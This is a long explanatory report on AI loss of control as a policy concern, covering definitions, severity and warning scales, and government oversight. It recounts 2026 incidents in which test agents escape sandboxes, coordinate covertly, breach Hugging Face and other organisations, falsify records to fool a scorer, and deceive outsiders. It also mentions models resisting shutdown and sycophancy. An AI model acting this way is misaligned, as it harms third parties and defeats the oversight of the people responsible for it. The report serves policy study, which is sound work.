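# Loss of control over AI systems as a policy concern: rapid progress, opacity, profit pressure and dependence

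## Why governments worry about losing control of AI systems

Loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that none of the people accountable for the system can direct, correct, restrict or stop it in the time the situation allows, and that regaining that ability is very costly or impossible. Some other definitions are much weaker. Governments now treat loss of control as a possibility to plan for. In his annual threat update in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", but added that he was not predicting film plots. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of the UK Parliament, quoted him in a paper for a debate in January 2026. According to the paper, experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet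 undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities required. The experts disagreed about when, if ever, the danger would become significant. Six months later, forty scientists and other experts wrote in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

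### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A single general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as screening retinal scans for disease.

Engineers build a frontier model by setting up a mathematical structure with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, and running an automatic procedure that changes the weights until the outputs improve. They do not write the rules by which the model answers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from text, images and code, which the United Nations panel calls human cultural traces. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a unit of text usually smaller than a word. When a prediction is off, the procedure adjusts the weights to make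 the right token slightly more probable next time. From an enormous body of text, the model picks up grammar, style and patterns of reasoning, along with traces of human goals and intentions, but it does not automatically become accurate. Putting another person's name into a true sentence can make it false while it still reads just as smoothly, so the panel warns users not to treat confident language as a sign of reliability.

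In later stages of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can check whether code runs or whether a calculation is correct. Developers increasingly rely on such automatic scoring, and on artificially generated data, because good human-labelled material has become a bottleneck.

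Developers thus choose the data and the rewards, but the resulting behaviour can differ from what they wanted. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A familiar example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. People prefer answers that agree with them, so training chatbots to give answers people prefer also rewards agreement, even if no one instructs them to flatter. The panel considers sycophancy a prominent alignment failure and links it to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

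### From models to agents

A chatbot answers a question, and a person then decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. To build one, a developer connects a model to the tools and runs it in a loop. The model receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes the task or someone interrupts it. Agents can run code, operate an entire computer and manage other agents.

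A reader may still reject a misaligned chatbot's bad answer, but a misaligned agent may have deleted a file or sent a payment before anyone checks. The United Nations panel calls the shift to agents "a governance step change", arguing that existing institutions developed around software that waits for a person to decide.

Few organisations have the computing power, data and engineering talent to train frontier models. In the opinion article *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Gordon Goldstein lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry's leaders. By the panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, with private firms accounting for 91 per cent of the total. These counts probably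 understate how few organisations are frontier developers (companies that train frontier models), because "notable" is a wider class than "frontier". The panel adds that US and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Managers of private firms therefore make many decisions about training data, safeguards and the conditions for release.

### What oversight consists of

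Oversight of a frontier model has three parts: testing before release, monitoring in use, and the power to restrict or withdraw the model.

Testers assess a new model using benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and exercises that probe for dangerous abilities. Among other things, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. But most of the methods come from the companies whose models are being tested, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessors follow a common standard.

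Once a model is in use, developers can study usage patterns and collect reports of incidents. The AI Security Institute also designs setups for agents in which one AI system monitors another and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to audit. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. There is no common standard yet for how developers should analyse usage without invading privacy.

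Restriction can mean taking a tool away from an agent, blocking a group of users or shutting a model off. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) describes a recent case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it help find software vulnerabilities. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. The government was concerned about misuse by people, and neither model had escaped anyone's control. But the episode shows that a government can have a frontier model switched off within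 days when one company runs the model on computers it controls.

Some developers publish their models' weights, as with the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run a copy, and neither the developer nor a government can recall it.

### How the concern reached governments

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, set out the core of the problem more than sixty years ago. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always intervene in its operation. His counterexample was a checkers program that used its past results to adjust how much importance it gave to different features of the game. After ten to twenty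 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener argued that machines act much faster than people, even where they are no more intelligent. People may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when even sound criticism is too late to prevent anything. He compared this with a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. He also saw that being physically able to stop a machine is not enough. A patient with ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because the body sends no information about its own position. Likewise, people with a working off switch may not know in time that they should use it. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts such a machine should be quite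 sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Wiener's argument assumes only that a machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing. The machine need not be cleverer than its makers, so the argument applies to an AI agent as easily as to a checkers program. Four years later, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener added another danger, that people would hand their decisions to machines out of laziness or cowardice. If they did, he said, they would have themselves to blame for the trouble.

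For most of the following decades, mainly specialists discussed the question. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of advanced models, as Goldstein recounts. In November of that year, the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the resulting declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". One reason they gave was that the capabilities of these models are poorly understood and therefore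 hard to predict. The declaration was not binding, but it put control on the agenda of governments that agree on little else in technology policy.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The participating countries also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, the report distinguishes two routes to loss of control. On the passive route, people stop exercising proper oversight because a system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, because they trust automated decisions too readily, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. On the active route, AI systems themselves undermine control, either because somebody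 designed them to or because of misalignment. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gives loss of control its own section under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

Government attention has been uneven, and legislation has lagged behind it. The 2025 summit in Paris focused on inclusion and sustainability, and the UK government declined to sign its closing statement. The UK had done more than most governments to raise the subject, but at the start of 2026 it still had no law specific to AI.

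The United Nations took up the matter through two expert groups. The first, the UN AI Advisory Body, concluded in *Governing AI for Humanity* that no one understands the inner workings of AI well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve. In 2025 the General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence but not prescribe policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in February 2026 that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", as quoted in Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

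In its Preliminary Report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel wrote, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel added that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The press widely summed up the report as finding that science offers no guarantee of human control. This is a broader claim than the panel's sentence, because an agent that ignores an instruction has not necessarily escaped control, since someone may notice and stop it. The press summary is fair if one also counts the panel's statement that reliable methods of control are lacking. The finding is not a forecast, however, because it describes the state of knowledge and doesn't estimate how probable a loss of control is.

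The members serve in a personal capacity and endorse the text as a broad consensus, not line by line. The report does not represent the official view of the United Nations, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. A first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

The panel also described what it called an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before making far-reaching decisions, but research lags behind the technology, so a government that waits for firm findings may miss its chance to intervene. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres's message to governments was "do not wait".

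### The concern as four claims

The concern about losing control of AI systems combines four claims. AI capabilities advance faster than overseers can test, understand and regulate them. Overseers know too little about the models, which are hard to interpret, and about the companies, which keep much of what they know to themselves. Commercial pressure leads developers to release systems before they can adequately control them. And as institutions come to depend on AI systems, switching one off becomes so disruptive that those with the power to do it will hesitate.

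Engineers can help address the problems of rapid progress, opacity, profit pressure and dependence, but they cannot fully solve any of them. Better tools may shorten safety tests, but only a public authority can require every developer to pass them before release, and it needs competent staff to judge the results. According to the United Nations panel, most governments lack such staff, even in advanced economies. Research on opacity may one day show what goes on inside a model, but outside evaluators will still need access to the model, which a company may refuse unless the law requires it.

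The problem with commercial pressure is an externality, meaning that harm from an activity falls on people other than those who choose it and profit from it. A developer loses revenue by delaying a release, while other people may bear much of the harm if it releases too early. Bengio told Abdulla that AI could be developed with far more emphasis on factual accuracy, but that this "may not be the most profitable way". A safer design like this can go unused for years unless customers, courts or regulators give companies a reason to adopt it.

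Dependence means that control over an AI system also rests with the organisations that use it. A developer can supply an off switch, but whether a hospital or a tax office can manage without the system depends on the staff it has kept, the skills they still practise and the terms of its contracts. Countries face the same problem. The panel writes that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, its customers abroad lost them because of an order from a government that was not their own.

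## What it means to control an AI system, and to lose control of one

An operator can have some of the abilities that make up control (to direct, correct, restrict and stop a system) without having others. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model can stop using it at any moment but cannot correct it, because only the developer can retrain the model. Control also depends on how quickly the operator can act compared with the system. An operator who needs an hour to halt a program has enough control if the program drafts monthly reports, but hardly any if it places a thousand orders a second.

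Losing control is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition in other industries. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Cybersecurity officials use it for unauthorised access to personal data. None of these meanings fits AI neatly, partly because aircraft and fuel rods do not plan their actions, as an AI system can.

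### Command over a machine, or achieving what one set out to do

Most writers on AI treat control as something people have over a machine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out why people want control. For example, a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals reached by luck.

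On this account, a person, company or state needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set its goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; Wiener's example of failed sensing is a patient with ataxia. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Finally, the people and systems that do the work must pursue compatible goals. AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. For example, if a court receives large amounts of false evidence generated by AI, its judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has disobeyed them.

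Chin and colleagues add that one must always ask who is in control, and at what level. A shop manager may lose control of a chatbot that promises customers refunds against company policy, while the company still controls its finances.

The objection is fair, since an obedient system can still leave people worse off. But Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed, and it is hard to see how a regulator could attach a duty to something so common. Their wider definition is useful for judging how much a failure matters to the people affected. The narrower idea of command, on which the official definitions all rest, works better for deciding whether a particular AI system is out of control.

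### The definitions in official use

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" only for cases where general-purpose systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a stolen model that obeys the thief, because someone still controls it, and a failure that an engineer can fix in an afternoon. The definition does include cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which, as Stix and colleagues noticed, left it unclear whether those cases would count.

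The United Nations panel describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop AI systems. This sets a lower bar than definitions that include a condition about recovering control. Under the panel's description, a system that obeys nine out of ten stop orders is not reliably controlled, even if someone always manages to stop it eventually.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, comes close to the panel's wording when it refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the Code's next sentence, which lists where such risks may arise, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to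 changes in a model's goals. Every item on the list concerns a model's traits or behaviour, so it leaves out causes such as staff no longer checking the model's work.

The Code's definition, read literally, covers ordinary mishaps. Stix and colleagues mention an AI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, so the user could not "reliably direct" it. They argue that the drafters cannot have meant to include such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk. Such a risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread from a model to the many businesses that build on it. Their reading is probably right, although it makes the definition depend on a condition elsewhere in the document.

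California took another approach in Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025. According to Stix and colleagues, the law includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and does not define "loss of control".

The broadest wording comes from a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It covers an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", operates beyond its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism, among other things. The bill mentions harm to humanity only in its last, catch-all item. On a natural reading, a loss-of-control scenario would therefore include an agent booking the wrong train because it misunderstood an instruction.

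### Two scales of severity

Several researchers have concluded that a yes-or-no definition of loss of control is inadequate. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that the term currently covers both a chatbot that gets around a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources across the globe. They prefer to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, and two groups have proposed ways to grade it.

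Stix and colleagues built their scale from the literature. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of those gave enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The scale has two measures:

- Severity is the number of people an event affects and how badly it affects them.
- Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm. This includes preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set in motion, much as one might stop a row of dominoes halfway.

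The scale has three bands. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at enormous cost. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the one billion dollar threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data became a national-level event.

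They then converted dollars into a score on a logarithmic scale. Damage of $1 scores 0, damage of $550 trillion scores 100, and every tenfold increase adds about 7 points, which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62. Eight of the 12 scenarios counted as bounded loss and four as strict loss. Since none fell below the line, Stix and colleagues infer that deviation is not loss of control. That inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write scenarios about advanced AI mostly write about disasters, and their choice of subject does not determine what a statute should cover.

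A bigger problem with the scale is that both measures come from the same number. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they reused their economic estimate of severity. They treat the two as roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted and invite others to find a better method. For now, the scale measures only economic losses, so an escape that nobody could ever reverse would score zero on persistence if it had not yet caused any.

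*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. The paper borrows the intelligence services' practice of watching for signs of an attack before it happens. It lists seven kinds of behaviour as warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and gradual drift. It also sets five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

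| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different deployments, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
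| 5, emergency | Compromised controls, corrections that do not work, and harm on a large scale |

These levels mostly describe the state of the evidence across many systems, just as a national terrorism threat level describes a country's situation and not a single plot. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but they report that all seven signs have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products, which rules out levels 0 and 1 according to their table. They also warn that by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in large-scale use.

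### Malfunction, misuse and lawful harm

A system malfunctions when it fails to do its job. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has malfunctioned, but its user can still ignore the answer and its developer can still withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such failures from loss of control, which in their scenarios requires far more capable systems that use their abilities to undermine oversight.

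Safety engineers define loss of control much more broadly. Barrett and colleagues work with a method that models any operation, including its staff and managers, as a set of controllers and the processes they control. On this view, every accident involves a loss of control, because something left the safe limits that a controller should have kept it within. This can happen even if every component works as intended. The definition works well for investigating accidents, but an engineer's incident report may use the phrase for an event that no government would call a loss of control over AI.

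In misuse, a person directs an AI system to cause harm. Bollinger and colleagues describe the AI as a tool and the human as the threat. The distinction between misuse and loss of control usually holds, but misuse can cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that people might deliberately design or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they have grown attached to a system and want to free it from restrictions. The difference is whether anyone, including the culprit, can still stop the system. A fraudster can stop his phishing agent whenever he likes, but if he releases an agent that copies itself and ignores him, he loses control of it along with everyone else.

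A company's lawful but harmful decision is a separate case. Suppose an insurer sets its claims model to reject more applications because rejections save money. Customers suffer and the law may need changing, but the managers still have control, which they are using badly, because they could reverse the setting tomorrow. Chin and colleagues would add that the customers may have lost control over something important in their own lives. That is true and may be a good reason to regulate the insurer, but better ways to switch the model off would not help those customers.

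### Undermined control and surrendered control

Loss of control can be active, when an AI system undermines people's control, or passive, when people surrender it. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to the active kind and cover some scenarios similar to the passive kind separately, when they discuss human autonomy.

According to one account, three conditions must hold for a system to undermine control. One is that the system has *sufficient capabilities*, such as the ability to carry out long plans, deceive people, evade monitoring, recognise when it is being tested and copy itself to other computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

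The system must also have a *harmful propensity*, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities against its overseers. A person may have instructed it to do so, or training may have rewarded the wrong thing, as happens with sycophancy. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that its answers were correct without making them more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

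Lastly, people must have put the system in an *enabling environment*. Whether an environment is enabling depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An agent that can create new computing resources in the cloud has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Stix and colleagues dispute that loss of control requires an AI system to have a harmful propensity. They argue that a highly capable system with wide access leaves society in a "state of vulnerability", in which either misalignment or a malfunction could start a catastrophe. If they are right, solving misalignment would not end the danger, and limits on access and permissions would still be necessary. Officials can also set these limits now, without waiting for researchers to agree on which capabilities matter.

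People can give up control to an AI system that has no harmful tendencies. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, and found a common pattern. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and eventually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Agents already in use are capable enough for this to happen.

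Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the Soviet Union to illustrate the difference between losing control *to* a system and losing control *of* one. Citizens who had supported the Bolsheviks' promises lost control to the system as they gradually ceded property and free speech to the party. Meanwhile, leaders and members lost control of the system as it developed behaviour that none of them fully controlled and came to exist mainly to preserve itself. Both could also happen at once with AI. For example, staff who have stopped reading an agent's logs are badly placed to notice when it starts to deceive them.

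The two forms leave evidence in different places. Laboratory tests for deception may catch a model that would undermine control, but they will not reveal that nobody in an office has overruled the software in a year. That evidence is in the office's records and habits. Barrett and colleagues note that loss of control might be instantaneous or take years, and either form can be fast or slow. A ministry can give up a great deal of control in a single contract, while a system that undermines control might do so in small steps.

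### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how much the definitions differ. In each case the system runs on a frontier model, because some of the definitions cover only such systems.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | UN panel | EU Code, read literally | California's SB 53 | Scale of Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program loses money for ten minutes before staff halt it | No | No | Arguably | No | Deviation |
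| An agent ignores a stop order, and engineers cut it off within the hour | No | Arguably | Yes | No, if nobody is hurt | Deviation |
| Officials could stop a benefits system but dare not | No | Arguably | No | Unclear | No clear place |
| A model runs on servers that nobody can reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it injures or kills someone | No clear place until it does damage |

A bank's trading program misreads a price feed and loses 40 million dollars before a trader stops it with the halt button. This is a malfunction. It would come under the EU Code only if one looked solely at the ten minutes in which nobody was directing the program and ignored the requirement of a significant effect on the market. It would fall under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose wording is so broad that regulators would receive a stream of reports about software faults and could easily miss real warnings among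 them. The scale of Stix and colleagues works sensibly here, but if the program had lost two billion dollars in the same ten minutes, the event would count as bounded loss of control even though the button worked at the first attempt.

An agent doing maintenance on a company's servers is ordered to stop but carries on until engineers revoke its passwords fifty minutes later. For Bengio and colleagues, this falls well short of loss of control, because the engineers regained control quickly and easily. The EU Code defines loss of control as a risk rather than an event, so the incident matters as evidence that people cannot reliably shut the model down, even if it did no damage. On the warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, one such incident in real use points to level 2. If the agent had also lied about what it was doing, the same system would have shown two warning signs, which would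 point to level 3.

A law that required reports only of irrecoverable losses of control would not cover this case. Yet a regulator could learn most from it, because the agent resisted and people can still find out why. Stix and colleagues, who do not count deviations as loss of control, concede that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a much lower threshold than a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a single definition will not suit both.

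A ministry pays benefits to four million people through an AI system that officials suspect of rejecting valid claims. They can switch it off, but they leave it running because nobody is left who could make the payments another way. The case meets only part of the definition in the International AI Safety Report, since fully regaining control would be extremely costly but the system is not outside everyone's control. Under the EU Code, officials can still shut the model down, and none of the listed causes applies. The UN panel's wording may or may not cover the case, depending on whether officials count as unable to stop a system when they have no other way to do its work. If the system behaves as its designers intended, it may show none of the seven warning signs and remain at level 0, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would recognise a loss of control to AI.

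The account by Chin and colleagues is the most useful here. If the ministry can no longer change the rules about who receives a benefit, it can no longer reset its own goals, even if the software follows every instruction. In the strict sense, the officials have given up much of their control but not lost it, because they could still stop the system, though with terrible consequences. Lawmakers who define loss of control by what a model does will miss this case. To cover it, they would have to place duties on the ministry, such as keeping enough trained staff, and testing the developer's model would not replace those duties.

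If a model copies its weights to rented servers in several countries, nobody directs the copies, and nobody can find or reach all the machines, then control has been lost under the official definitions that describe loss of control. This is true even if the developer can still shut down the original. A published model that people download and run is different, because each of those people can switch off their own copy.

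The disagreement is over whether the escape matters before it causes harm. Barrett and colleagues contrast the view that losing control is a harm in itself with the more common view that it is a hazardous state from which harm may follow. If the copies do nothing noticeable for six months, they have caused no losses and so have no meaningful place on the scale of Stix and colleagues. On the warning scale they fit level 4, since level 5 requires large-scale harm or effects that cascade through other systems. Under California's loss-of-control heading, a developer that knew about the copies would have nothing to report until they injured or killed someone. If legislators want to hear of such an escape while investigators can still trace the servers, they have to make the escape itself reportable.

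## Cases in which AI agents acted outside their permissions

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real organisations or people without permission. All three had been running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such tests show how much damage a model could do if misused. Testers commonly switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack.

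### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

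OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual safeguards reduced. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

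The fullest account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. These include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Claims about the agents' beliefs or motives rest largely on this text, which may not give the real causes of their behaviour.

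On 8 July, an agent with an apparently impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They pooled discoveries, divided up the work and took assignments from a few coordinating agents. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

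The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so they could have scored full marks with the flags they already had. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for answers.

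The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm, and a fellow agent ordered it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7 per cent succeeded in places, though only in small trials. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. On a larger scale, however, the same falsifications would have misled anyone who relied on those records.

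Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In May, agents in training had begun to leave one another notes and had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down the shared service, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again through a different weakness. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response had not understood why the first message board mattered.

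Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to its internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day prompted an investigation. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

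The attack had slowed well before that. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI began halting the remaining ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It reported that it had shut down the research model by 23 July, but staff later found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July. The company also delayed its frontier training runs.

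In total, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They copied some private test data into public datasets. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Such tampering could have harmed many other organisations. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

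### A government test with an open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* reviews 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks. The agents did not need to escape from anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters so that they could work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore included an unauthorised action, compared with about one in 12 runs overall. However, most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

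That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code. One agent also left instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found the instructions and reused its accounts.

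The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on watchful people rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

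The test's design explains part of this conduct. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and faulty prompts in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. But in other runs, an agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions needed to solve it properly. AISI has not established when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the people it deceived were part of a fictional exercise.

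### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had left an internet connection open, although the prompts described a simulation without internet access.

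Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. Its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it went on to conclude that the environment was a simulation.
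- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

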